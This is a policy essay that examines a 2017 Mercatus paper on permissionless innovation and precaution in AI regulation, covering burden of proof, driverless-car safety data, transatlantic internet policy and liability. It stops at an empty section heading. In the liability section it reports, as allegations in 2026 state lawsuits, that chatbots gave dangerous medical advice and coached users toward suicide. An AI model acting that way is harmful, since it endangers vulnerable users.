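# "Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy" (Mercatus Center, 2017) and the Case for Permissionless Innovation in AI

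## The paper and the two policy defaults it compares

Permissionless innovation is a policy default that lets people try new technologies without prior approval unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017) argued that the United States should apply this default to artificial intelligence. They said governments should let developers build and release AI systems, and should deal with problems as they appear, mainly through existing law and voluntary standards. They argued against the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting against possible harm before anyone has proved it. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, published the 54-page paper in August 2017, when a typical AI product did one narrow job, such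 as filtering spam or trading shares. The authors called such systems weak AI and expected most AI to stay weak for decades.

### The authors and the occasion

Adam Thierer was a senior research fellow at Mercatus and had earlier worked at two Washington think tanks, the libertarian Cato Institute and the conservative Heritage Foundation. Andrea Castillo O'Sullivan managed the centre's technology policy programme and had co-written a primer on Bitcoin. Raymond Russell, an undergraduate in physics and economics, was a Google Policy Fellow there in 2016. Private donors fund Mercatus, and foundations tied to the industrialist Charles Koch have long been prominent among them. The paper names no funder of its own. Thierer also wrote for the Technology Liberation Front, a blog "dedicated to keeping politicians' hands off the 'net", which published his talk *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean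 Anything?* (2017) three months before the paper came out.

The argument is mostly libertarian, as a reader would expect, but the authors discuss a universal basic income and a larger tax credit for low-paid workers as possible answers to automation. They also accept that software used in policing and criminal sentencing may need more public oversight, because the state itself is the user.

The paper's definition of permissionless innovation comes almost word for word from Thierer's book, *Permissionless Innovation* (2016). Thierer and his co-authors take from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky the idea that societies learn safety by trial and error, while regulators who must guess in advance often guess wrong. They take the maxim that regulation is "a last recourse" from Ithiel de Sola Pool, a communications scholar. Pool was writing in 1983 about the regulation of communication, and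 Americans have a constitutional reason, the First Amendment, to distrust prior restraints on speech. Thierer and his co-authors apply the phrase "prior restraint" to technology in general, along with Pool's view of who bears the burden of proof. The constitutional reason does not automatically apply to technologies such as driverless cars, so they base their argument on the benefits of innovation instead.

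A White House consultation prompted the paper. In May 2016 the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, announced four public workshops on AI, and that summer it asked for written comments. The federal government had paid little attention to AI before then. Calo (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, found no congressional hearings on it earlier than 2016. On 22 July, the last day for comments, Thierer and Castillo (2016) filed *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a five-page outline of the later paper with the same definition, the same appeal to the history of the internet and many of the same opponents. The authors were surprised to find that the strictest recommendations in other submissions came more from worry about discrimination than from worry about jobs. A White House report on big data, also from May 2016, asked programmers to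 build fairness into their systems from the first step, and the authors feared that regulators would end up supervising every stage of writing and testing code.

Legal scholars had meanwhile drawn up firmer plans, and the paper opposes five of them:

- Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, outlined an Artificial Intelligence Development Act, under which a new agency would certify AI systems as safe.
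- Ryan Calo proposed a Federal Robotics Commission in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, which the Brookings Institution published in 2014.
- Andrew Tutt, in "An FDA for Algorithms", wanted a new federal agency to vet certain risky algorithms before sale, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) vets drugs.
- Frank Pasquale called for a Federal Search Commission whose officials could look inside search engines for illegitimate manipulation.
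- Danielle Keats Citron argued for "technological due process", with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, auditing companies' proprietary software.

These plans differ from one another more than the paper indicates. Only Tutt's would keep a product off the market until an official approved it. Scherer wanted "an indirect form of AI regulation based on differential tort liability": a company could still sell an uncertified system, but would face much heavier liability if that system hurt someone. Calo rejected an enforcement body modeled on the FTC or the FDA and wanted a repository of expertise instead, as Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* pointed out. Pasquale and Citron wanted inspection, which does not by itself require anyone to get permission before launching.

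Thierer and colleagues respond separately to calls for audits. They argue that an inspector may learn very little from the code of a program that has taught itself, and that a confidential government audit replaces one opaque power with another. But they generally treat these plans as precautionary. In the 2016 filing, Thierer and Castillo wrote without qualification that such proposals rest on precautionary reasoning. The 2017 paper limits the charge to proposals that give regulators "broad prohibitory authorities". That is fairer, though the list of proposals before the sentence hardly changed, and on a strict reading the charge now fits Tutt's proposal and perhaps no other.

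### Who has to prove what

"Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy" defines permissionless innovation as the idea that trying out new technologies and business models "should generally be permitted by default". Innovation should continue unless someone can make a "compelling case" that an invention will seriously harm society. Problems, "if they develop at all, can be addressed later."

The authors then give the approach three attributes. First, policymakers should avoid prior restraints, treating an innovation as innocent until proven guilty and constraining it only as a last resort. Legislators should also say early how old rules apply to new products and loosen the rules that fit badly, since uncertainty can deter a founder as much as a strict law can. Second, policy should be based on evidence rather than fear, which for the authors means not legislating on worst-case hypotheticals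 and usually acting after the fact. Third, policymakers should prefer bottom-up solutions to commands from above: education, social pressure, voluntary self-regulation, and enforcement of existing law, especially the judge-made common law under which injured people sue.

These claims have qualifications that are easy to miss. The default "generally" holds, after-the-fact action is "usually" best, and bottom-up solutions are "almost always" better. Thierer says in his book that he is not defending "an absolutist position that denies any role for government".

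Thierer's *Who Really Believes in “Permissionless Innovation”?* (2013) used "permissionless innovation" to mean "complete freedom to experiment and innovate". Between that and precaution it placed "permissioned innovation", which meant general freedom with the possibility of a later restriction. The 2017 paper calls almost the same middle position permissionless, and Thierer's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) uses "permissioned innovation" as another name for the precautionary principle. The view he defends has moved toward the centre of his 2013 scale, but his later terms no longer give that centre a separate name, which makes the choice between the two defaults look starker than it is.

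The two defaults differ in who has the burden of proof. If tests plainly show that a system is dangerous, both keep it off the market. If tests could show just as plainly that it is safe, both would allow it. The defaults lead to different results only when the evidence is unclear, as it normally is for a new technology, because whoever has to prove something then loses. Thierer and colleagues put the burden on a technology's critics, who "should bear the burden of proving the harms they allege". In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything?* Thierer says that his default "switches" the burden to them. But most American software in 2017 could already be released without anyone's consent, so there was nothing to switch. The phrase used in "Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy", a "continuing embrace" of permissionless innovation, is more accurate.

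Thierer's leading premise in the talk for placing the burden of proof on critics is that innovation is "the single most important determinant of long-term human well-being". If so, wrongly blocking a good technology will on average do more harm than wrongly allowing a bad one, so doubt should favour release. If a harmless system would bring society a benefit B and a harmful one would do damage H, release is beneficial on average as long as the chance of harm is below B/(B + H). When B and H are equal, that threshold is one half, and a critic has a good deal to prove. When H is ninety-nine times B, the threshold falls to one in a hundred, and a modest suspicion is enough to justify blocking release. (This calculation leaves out what people learn from a release, which raises the threshold, and irreversible damage, which makes H larger.) The premise therefore supports a presumption in favour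 of releasing ordinary technologies, and a weaker one, or none, as the stakes rise. "Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy" partly concedes this in a footnote that allows for more regulation where catastrophe is highly probable and immediate.

Legislatures also have to decide how heavy the burden of proof is and which harms count, as well as who carries the burden. They could let a regulator act on reasonable suspicion instead of requiring a compelling case. They could ask a developer to show that a product is about as safe as whatever it replaces, instead of asking for proof that it is harmless. The paper compares a heavy burden on critics with an impossible burden on developers, and much of actual regulation lies between the two.

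### Strong and weak precaution

"Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy" defines the precautionary principle as the belief that innovations should be "curtailed or disallowed until their developers can prove" that they will cause no harm to individuals, groups, particular entities, cultural norms, or existing laws and traditions. Nobody could meet that burden of proof. The printing press, for example, would have failed because of its effect on traditions alone.

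Official versions of the precautionary principle are less demanding. The best known is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the United Nations' environmental summit in 1992. It bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This rules out one reason for delay but places no burden on developers.

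In its 2000 communication on the precautionary principle, the European Commission said that a precautionary measure should be proportionate, follow an examination of the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, and be open to revision as the science improves. Producers had to show safety for products that already required authorisation by law, such as drugs and pesticides. For other products, an authority might shift the burden of proof to the producer in a particular case, but the Commission declined to make that a general rule. The paper's definition of the precautionary principle is roughly the general rule that the Commission declined to adopt.

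The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Thierer often cites, sorted these wordings into weak and strong. Under a weak version, regulators need not wait for decisive evidence of harm before they act. A strong version requires them to act whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost, and it usually makes the promoter of an activity prove that it is safe. Sunstein had few objections to weak precaution, but he thought strong precaution was self-defeating because regulation carries risks of its own, so a rule against all risk would forbid regulation too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, records his warning of a "paralysing effect" together with a complaint from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London. But the institute asked for "a more proportionate application"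 of the principle, which is roughly what the Commission had promised.

By its own definition of precaution, the paper refutes only the strong version of the precautionary principle, but some of its reasoning applies more broadly. Its complaint that agencies are slow, rigid and bad at forecasting counts against any licensing scheme, including one that a legislature adopts on weakly precautionary grounds. It counts much less against a duty to report accidents or to label a product's limits. The paper also conflicts with the weak version over evidence, since a Rio-style regulator may act on a well-founded suspicion while the paper requires proof of harm. But the paper never argues this narrower point on its own, and it applies the word "precaution" more widely than its definition allows. Its main example is the European Union's 1995 data protection directive, which mostly set rules for collecting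 and using personal data and imposed no general duty to prove new products harmless.

Thierer was aware of this range, though the August paper doesn't mention it. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything?* he told his audience that the principle "is not always as rigid as its critics sometimes suggest" and comes in as many flavours as ice cream. He also said that neither camp has an agreed definition of technological harm. The book, too, allows for "at least a light version of the precautionary principle" in extreme cases.

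Rosner and Bakir (2021) address this gap in *Governing Philosophies in Technology Policy*. Gilad Rosner, of the Internet of Things Privacy Forum, and Vian Bakir, of Bangor University, argued that in parts of American and British policymaking, precaution had come to be presented as close to Luddism in order to advance a libertarian agenda. *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, from the Emotional AI Lab, summarizes their white paper as urging officials to use the language of precaution openly, drop "straw man caricatures", and reject the "false choice of innovation versus regulation". Their case study was the European Union's AI regulation, then a draft. It would ban a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and leave low-risk systems to voluntary codes of conduct and some transparency duties, tools that Thierer himself recommends.

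The charge of caricature holds up well against the definition in the 2017 paper. Rosner and Bakir weaken it, though, by describing permissionless innovation as a doctrine that treats government regulation as the enemy of innovation, which ignores every qualification in Thierer's book. *The innovation governance dilemma* (2020), Thomas Hemphill's comparison of four approaches, found that permissionless innovation and "responsible innovation", a school that leans toward anticipating harm, share substantially more than divides them. The European example also proves less than it seems to, because although a law can ban one system and leave another alone, at any given time the developer of a single system either may release it or may not.

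Thierer made much the same reply in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*. He granted that many hybrids lie between the two poles, but argued that a legislature must still decide whether the initial legal default is closer to the red light or the green. He is right as a matter of law, since passing no law also sets a default, usually a permissive one. But that doesn't mean all of AI needs the same default. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* itself advises policymakers to distinguish between applications and fit the rules to each, which could mean a green light for photo filters and a red one for surgical robots.

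The 2022 essay also still treats precaution as the strong version. Thierer quotes the Wingspread Statement, which a group of academics and activists drew up in Wisconsin in 1998 and which calls for precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". He also quotes Sunstein's remark that under every version, regulators should guard against potential harms despite uncertainty. He concludes that under almost all versions innovation is "guilty until proven innocent". That description fits Wingspread, which puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, but it doesn't fit Rio, which does not. A government can act against an uncertain danger without presuming that an innovation is harmful until proven safe.

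### A diagnosis program under each rule

An invented case shows how much the version matters. A company has built a program that estimates the chance of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a photograph of a mole. In the company's own tests, it did about as well as dermatologists, but most of the photographs showed light skin, and nobody knows how it performs on dark skin. The default matters here because the evidence is unclear.

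If permissionless innovation is the general rule, the company starts selling. A doctor who suspects that the program misses cancers in darker-skinned patients has to make a compelling case. At first she can't, because the company holds the test data and a missed melanoma may take a long time to become apparent. Meanwhile, the program catches some cancers that would otherwise have been missed, and its errors help improve it if anyone collects them. Patients it fails can sue, and the FTC can act if the advertising was deceptive.

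Strong precaution keeps the program off the market until the company proves that it will harm no one. No trial could prove this, because every diagnostic test misses some cases, as dermatologists do. The program therefore never reaches patients, and accident statistics don't record the harm to people whose cancers it would have caught.

A regulator who follows weak precaution may act on the gap in the data without proving that it has hurt anyone, but she must weigh the drawbacks of acting. She might let doctors use the program as a second opinion, require a label saying that the company has not tested it on dark skin, and have clinics report missed cancers, with a review after a year. She might also require a further trial before any sale if she judged the danger serious enough. Weak precaution is attractive because it leaves that choice open, but critics find it vague for the same reason.

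Thierer and colleagues would probably not insist on the freest treatment for medical uses, which they say need their own rules. They write that applications with more direct risks to health "could be studied to determine what kind of oversight is appropriate", and their concern is that medical rules might also be applied to harmless social media software. Thierer is harder on the existing system and blames the FDA's "highly precautionary approach" for scaring investors away from medical technology. Yet even for high-risk devices, the statute requires "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, not proof of harmlessness, and has the FDA weigh the probable benefit to health against the probable risk. The maker carries the burden of proof, as under strong precaution, but makers regularly meet it.

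## The arguments against requiring approval in advance

Thierer and colleagues do not number the steps of their case against prior approval, but it rests on four premises:

- AI will bring very large benefits.
- Regulators cannot tell in advance which systems will do harm.
- Delay costs lives, because a safer technology saves nobody until people can use it.
- Light rules made the American internet succeed, and strict rules held Europe back.

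Anyone who accepts all four will conclude that prior approval gives up a great deal for little protection.

### How large the benefits might be

The broadest forecast in the paper puts AI's worldwide economic effect at between $1.49 trillion and $2.95 trillion over ten years. Analysis Group, a consultancy, produced it for Facebook in 2016, using studies of broadband, mobile phones and industrial robots as benchmarks. Morgan Stanley analysts expected driverless cars alone to save the United States $1.3 trillion a year, or 8 percent of GDP, once they were fully adopted. Of that, $647 billion would come from less time lost in traffic, $488 billion from avoided accidents and $168 billion from fuel savings.

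These forecasts are hard to reconcile. Analysis Group's range works out to $149 billion to $295 billion a year for all of AI worldwide. Morgan Stanley's figure, for self-driving cars in one country, is more than four times the top of that range. Part of the gap arises because Analysis Group's forecast covers the next decade, while Morgan Stanley's covers a distant time when nearly every car drives itself. But forecasts this far apart support only a rough claim that the benefits will be large.

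Thierer and colleagues give a wrong figure for revenue from AI in healthcare. They have it rising from $633.8 million in 2014 to more than $6.6 trillion in 2021, which is twice the $3.1 trillion they give, from another firm, for the entire world AI market in 2024. They cite the market research company Frost & Sullivan (2016), whose own release forecast $6,662.2 million, or about $6.7 billion. That fits the release's growth rate of 40 percent a year, which gives a tenfold rise over seven years. The error probably didn't originate with Thierer and colleagues, because PR Newswire's copy of the release has "billion" where the original has "million".

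Correcting the figure hardly weakens the premise, since few people in this debate deny that AI could be worth trillions. The larger problem is that a forecast of AI's total value does not measure how much of that value society would lose under an approval rule. If a government licensed only surgical robots and driverless cars, spam filters would be as valuable as before. If it approved the robots and cars a year late, society would lose roughly a year of their benefits, less any harm that the review prevented. None of the forecasts compares a world with approval to a world without it, though Thierer and colleagues come closest with their estimate for driverless cars.

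### What regulators can foresee

Wildavsky, whose view of trial and error the paper adopts, argued that regulators go wrong because they write general rules for dangers that depend on particular circumstances. In his view, nobody can word a rule to cover every contingency without also forbidding some actions that would have made people safer. He also said that regulators make up for their wrong guesses with "blanket prohibitions".

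Safety rules can unintentionally outlaw a product that might be safer, as American car standards did with self-driving cars. *Comment on the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (Thierer and Watney, 2016), a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), quoted a former transport official as saying that the standards referred to human drivers 286 times and required features such as steering wheels and pedals, so a fully self-driving car would break more than a third of them.

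But this is a stronger argument against fixed standards than against prior approval. An official who reviews products one at a time could, if the law allowed it, approve a car with no steering wheel based on its test results.

Wildavsky's argument against what he called "trial without error" applies more closely to approval requirements. If people may do nothing until they know how it will turn out, they can do nothing at all. Even a milder rule makes trying new things more expensive, so people try fewer of them, and hazards that a new device might have removed remain. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* applies this argument to a strong version of precaution proposed in the Hawaii legislature, a bill that would have required "affirmative proof of safety" from AI developers and called for regulation even on speculative evidence.

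Most approval systems, though, include plenty of trial and error. Drug companies test on volunteers and carmakers test on closed tracks, and the regulator's job is to confine the errors to those tests until the product is good enough. Whether that works depends on the technology. A faulty brake will probably show up on a track, but a hiring program that is slightly unfair to one group may look fine until a thousand employers are using it. Wildavsky's point is strong in that case, because no reviewer could have learned of the fault beforehand. But the people harmed before the fault is discovered are job applicants who never agreed to take part in a trial.

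For AI in particular, Thierer and colleagues lean on Scherer, the legal scholar whose certification plan they oppose. Scherer gave four reasons why regulating AI in advance would be hard:

- Development may be discreet, because it needs little physical infrastructure.
- It may be discrete, because people can design the parts of a system separately, without conscious coordination.
- It may be diffuse, with dozens of contributors scattered around the world.
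- The result may be opaque, so that outsiders cannot detect a harmful feature.

The paper quotes this list in a footnote to support the suggestion that AI may make advance regulation wholly ineffective. It leaves out Scherer's next sentence, which warns that AI's autonomy might make regulation after the fact ineffective too, "particularly if an AI system poses a catastrophic risk". Opacity, for example, is as much a problem for an injured person's lawyer as for an inspector. Scherer concluded that effective regulation should still be possible, partly because large corporations were doing more and more of the development. Regulators can find large corporations, which weakens the worry about hidden and scattered projects. He thought specialised agencies were best placed to write the detailed rules, and courts to assign responsibility once harm had occurred.

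The paper may also be inconsistent about prediction. If nobody can foresee what AI will do, forecasts of benefit are as doubtful as forecasts of harm. Thierer and colleagues write that "we cannot predict with high certainty" what labour markets will look like in a decade or two, but a few lines later they state that automation will bring society net gains. They warn that predictions are difficult, but only after several pages of forecasts in the trillions.

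One option for defenders of permissionless innovation is to give up their forecasts and argue only from how little lawmakers can know. The law professor Gregory Dickinson takes roughly this approach in *Law Proofing the Future*, which draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek to argue that legislatures cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge that good technology rules would need. Nobody has to predict which inventions will succeed if thousands of developers and customers are free to try them.

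Thierer and Watney also argue that when we don't know what will happen, we should prefer the mistake that is easier to correct. They base this on the idea of error costs, which comes from antitrust scholarship. When a regulator wrongly allows a bad product, people see the harm and can withdraw it, but when she wrongly blocks a good one, nobody finds out what they missed. This argument is better than the ones based on forecasts because it works even if hopes and fears are equally unreliable.

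The difference between wrongly banning a product and wrongly allowing one is not as large as they suggest, though. Their own filing describes a wrongful ban that came to light. The government prohibited commercial use of the internet until the early 1990s, and the boom after it lifted the ban showed what the ban had prevented. Another country's experience without such a ban can show the same thing. Some wrongly allowed products also do damage that withdrawing them cannot undo.

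### Lives lost to delay

The harm done by caution is sometimes visible, and the paper's best example is the driverless car. More than 35,000 people died on American roads in 2015, and NHTSA attributed 94 percent of crashes to human error. If software drives better than people do, each year of delay means more deaths. Thierer and colleagues report that slowing deployment by 5 percent would cause 15,500 additional deaths over 31 years, a 10 percent slowdown 34,600 over 33 years, and a 25 percent slowdown 112,400 over 40 years.

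The figures come from Thierer and Watney, who were replying to NHTSA's suggestion that it might need power to approve automated vehicles before sale. They built their estimate in three steps. They drew an S-shaped curve for the share of driving that automated vehicles would take over, beginning in 2017 and levelling off at 95 percent after 30 years. They made the curve less steep by the chosen percentage, so that a 25 percent slowdown stretches 30 years to 40. Then they counted the deaths on each curve and subtracted. Their other assumptions were:

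- People would go on dying at a rate of 1.106 per hundred million miles in ordinary cars.
- Total driving would grow by 2 percent a year.
- Automated cars would be twice as safe as human drivers at first and ten times as safe by the end of the 30 years.
- Each automated car would cover one and a half times as many miles as a human-driven one.

Several of these choices are modest, and the last one lowers the estimate, since more driving means more crashes. But Thierer and Watney assume a slowdown instead of estimating one. They say that nobody can predict how much an approval process would slow deployment, so they try several percentages. They also assume that the cars are equally safe with or without a review. In their model, a review therefore cannot save any lives, and any delay must count as a loss.

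An approval process would have examined whether automated cars really were twice as safe. The evidence in 2016 was thin. Thierer and Watney pointed to Tesla's Autopilot, which had covered 222 million miles with one American death. The ordinary rate would give about two and a half deaths over that distance, but a system no safer than average would have had one or none about three times in ten by luck. Human drivers were also supervising Autopilot. Thierer and Watney admitted that the sample was too small to be reliable.

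Ten years later, much better evidence favours the case against requiring approval in advance. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, publishes its crash record against a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) covers driving up to September 2025. By June 2026, Waymo had reached 271.3 million driverless miles. It reported 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had (roughly 3 instead of 58), and 82 percent fewer crashes causing any injury. An opening assumption of "twice as safe" now looks cautious, since the cars are nearly twenty times as safe as human drivers on the first measure and five or six times as safe on the second.

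The comparison has limits. Waymo does the analysis itself, although it uses crash reports that federal rules require it to file and lets other researchers download the data. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas has snowy winters. Thierer and Watney counted deaths, which are still too rare to compare directly. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three fatal outcomes in 271 million miles. A good record at one company also doesn't guarantee that another company's software will be safe.

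Deployment has lagged far behind the 2016 curve. Waymo reported driving just over 4 million miles a week in 2026, or about 200 million a year. Americans drive around three trillion miles a year, so Waymo's cars cover about one mile in every 15,000, nine years after the start date Thierer and Watney used. During that time, federal regulators let carmakers certify their own vehicles. Federal design standards and state rules may have slowed deployment, but much of the delay probably came from the difficulty of building a car that could drive itself.

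Waymo also drove 55 percent of its miles in California, where a company needs state permits before it can carry passengers without a driver. So an approval requirement did not prevent most of this safety record, though it may have delayed it. Nobody knows how many more miles Waymo would have driven there without the permits.

The filing also warns about aircraft certification, which usually takes the Federal Aviation Administration three to five years for a new design and took eight for the Boeing 787. Thierer and Watney note that the cost of producing civilian aircraft has risen by 167 percent since 1985, compared with 43 percent for cars, and attribute part of the difference to the approval process. But they consider only money when discussing planes, although they counted lives when discussing cars. Travel on American airlines is far safer per mile than travel by car, and if certification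 deserves some of the blame for the higher cost, it may also deserve some of the credit for the safety.

The argument that survives is a good one for making decisions quickly. Once tests show that a technology is much safer than the one people already use, people will die while a regulator waits for it to be perfect, and she should count those deaths when she decides whether to wait. The argument is weaker as a case for skipping the tests, because without them nobody would know which technologies to approve quickly.

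### The internet in America and Europe

Much of the paper's argument depends on the history of internet policy. In 1994 the Clinton administration opened the internet to general commerce. Section 230, part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, protected online platforms from liability for what their users posted. In its 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, the White House asked governments to "avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce" and to let the private sector lead. The European Union, meanwhile, had adopted its data protection directive in 1995. By 2015, 11 of the 20 leading internet companies were American and none came from the EU.

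Thierer and colleagues explain how the directive could have produced this result. Its limits on collecting data held back advertising aimed at individual users, the business that made Google and Facebook rich. Investors then put less money into European start-ups, and fewer of those grew large. They cite the economists Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker for the effect on advertising, and Josh Lerner, who studied venture capital in online advertising companies, for the effect on investment. Lerner wrote his paper for Analysis Group, the consultancy that also produced the Facebook forecast.

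Advertising explains only part of the gap. Amazon grew by selling goods and Apple by selling devices. Apple and Microsoft also both began in the 1970s, long before the directive. The other nine companies in the top 20 came from China, Japan and South Korea. China licenses and censors its websites, so light rules cannot be the only route to a large internet industry.

Section 230 is an awkward example too. The paper's general advice is to allow products to be released without prior approval and let injured people sue, but Section 230 blocked many lawsuits over what internet firms' users did. Because American internet firms were free from both prior approval and much of this liability, their success doesn't show how an industry fares when it needs no approval but can still be sued.

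The transatlantic comparison remains popular with politicians. *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) recounts that Vice President JD Vance told the EU at an AI summit in 2025 that its digital rules had made it late to the race. The fullest reply is *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia. Bradford accepted that the gap is real, with European firms making up less than 4 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms and American firms 73 percent, but she traced it to four causes other than digital regulation. Europe's digital market is still split along national lines, which makes it hard for a company to grow across it. Its capital markets are underdeveloped, its bankruptcy laws punish founders who fail, and it has done little to attract foreign engineers.

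These causes explain Europe's lack of an Amazon or an Apple at least as well as the directive does. But Bradford also says that regulation of the tech industry "is not where the problem lies", which is harder to establish, because showing that four other things held Europe back does not show that regulation had no effect. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, also blamed the divided market and the shortage of venture finance, but he counted restrictive and inconsistent regulation among the causes.

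Thierer and colleagues themselves weaken the premise by reporting "a growing consensus" that much of the divergence is "fundamentally cultural", because Americans tolerate failure and Europeans fear it. If so, copying American rules would bring only part of American success. Thierer and colleagues could reply that law shapes culture. Bradford's point about bankruptcy supports this reply, since founders have good reason to fear failure if the law punishes it. But that would be a reason to reform bankruptcy law, which a country can do whether or not it licenses AI.

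The best evidence that European data rules have drawbacks is more recent than the paper. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018. The economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the regulation drove out about a third of the available apps and that launches of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have depended on data that their users never meant to share, but so large a loss probably included some useful products. But the GDPR did not require developers to get a regulator's approval before launching an app. The study measures the harm that strict data rules can do, and a requirement for prior approval might do more or less.

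## Remedies the paper prefers to prior approval

Thierer and colleagues oppose licensing but recommend other government action, reprinting a ten-point checklist that Thierer and Michael Wilt wrote for Mercatus in 2016. It begins with defending permissionless innovation as the default and removing old rules that keep newcomers out. The largest group of points leaves problems to insurers, competitors, industry bodies, public education and courts applying existing law. New legislation comes ninth, as "targeted, limited legal measures for truly hard problems", and must pass a strict cost-benefit test.

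The paper also recommends compensating people who lose work to automation, which the checklist doesn't mention.

### Existing law and liability

An after-the-fact remedy compensates the person who was hurt, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful. Thierer and colleagues name product-defect law, other torts, contract and property law, and class actions. They describe these remedies in two sentences, which is very little given that the remedies would replace much of what a regulator does. They warn in a footnote that an overly strict liability regime can also discourage innovation, but they don't say how strict is too strict.

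Under product liability, a maker may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product or a missing warning, in some cases even if it took reasonable care. Contract law lets customers enforce a company's promises, but terms of service often cap the damages, and a bystander has no contract to enforce. Consumer-protection law lets a state attorney general or the FTC sue over deceptive or unfair conduct without waiting for an injured customer to sue, and ask for penalties and a court order.

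A private suit for damages can remedy a harm only if the victim can show what caused it, the defendant has the money to pay, and money can repair it.

American states began suing chatbot companies under these laws in 2026. Kentucky sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* lists ten counts. Five use Florida's consumer law, and the rest are tort claims such as negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

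Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October. They accuse it of hurting children and deceiving adults, and Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to commit suicide (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

The suits support the paper's claim that existing law already covers a good deal of AI. Florida didn't need an AI statute to sue. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that usually wants more regulation, makes the same point in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*: "No law has an AI exemption." Such suits can also achieve a lot. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state.

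But the remedy is slow. The first state sued OpenAI over ChatGPT three and a half years after its release in November 2022, and the states still have to prove their claims. Causation will be hard to prove in the worst cases, because someone who dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot may also have been ill or isolated. The consumer-law counts partly avoid this difficulty, since a state can argue that OpenAI misled the public about safety without proving that the chatbot caused a particular death.

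A settlement also binds only the company that signs it. Levy notes that Meta's safety measures did not apply to the rest of the industry, although Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI's spokesman asked for policies covering "the entire AI industry — not just one company". A legislature can set such policies more directly than a court.

Some of the states' demands go well beyond compensation. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they would restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone can show that the models are aligned with human values. If a court agreed, the kind of lawsuit the paper recommends would put the burden of proof on the developer, which is the rule the paper opposes.

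A defendant can run out of money, as Character.AI's bankruptcy shows. Several families sued the company after their teenage children killed or harmed themselves. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let one mother's product-liability claims proceed, and in January 2026 the company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle several of the cases on undisclosed terms. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

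The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy, although its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company had never earned enough to cover its computing costs. Computing cost $10 million a month in 2025, while revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month, according to figures that 404 Media took from his court declaration, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). A company may therefore become unable to pay its victims for reasons that have little to do with their claims.

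The company asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In such a sale, the buyer generally takes the business without the old claims, and people who had claims share the proceeds with the other creditors. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists the winning bids as over $32 million for the platform and $20 million from Disney for a licence and certain other assets. Only $24.7 million of the platform bid was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

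If the court approves both sales, they will bring in about $45 million in cash, less than the company owed when it filed. Anyone still waiting for damages may have to compete for that money with suppliers and other creditors, unless an insurer or a co-defendant pays. The chatbot will continue under a new owner. State officials set nine conditions to protect users' data in the sale, but Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the draft contract included none of them.

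The economist Steven Shavell analysed this weakness of liability in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem". A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent harm larger than that, especially catastrophes. Compulsory insurance is the usual answer. Under the checklist, governments should wait for insurance markets to develop, but a start-up that would go bankrupt before paying a large judgment has little reason to buy much cover. Requiring insurance before release would limit permissionless innovation, though far less than requiring an official to approve the product.

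### Soft law and its record

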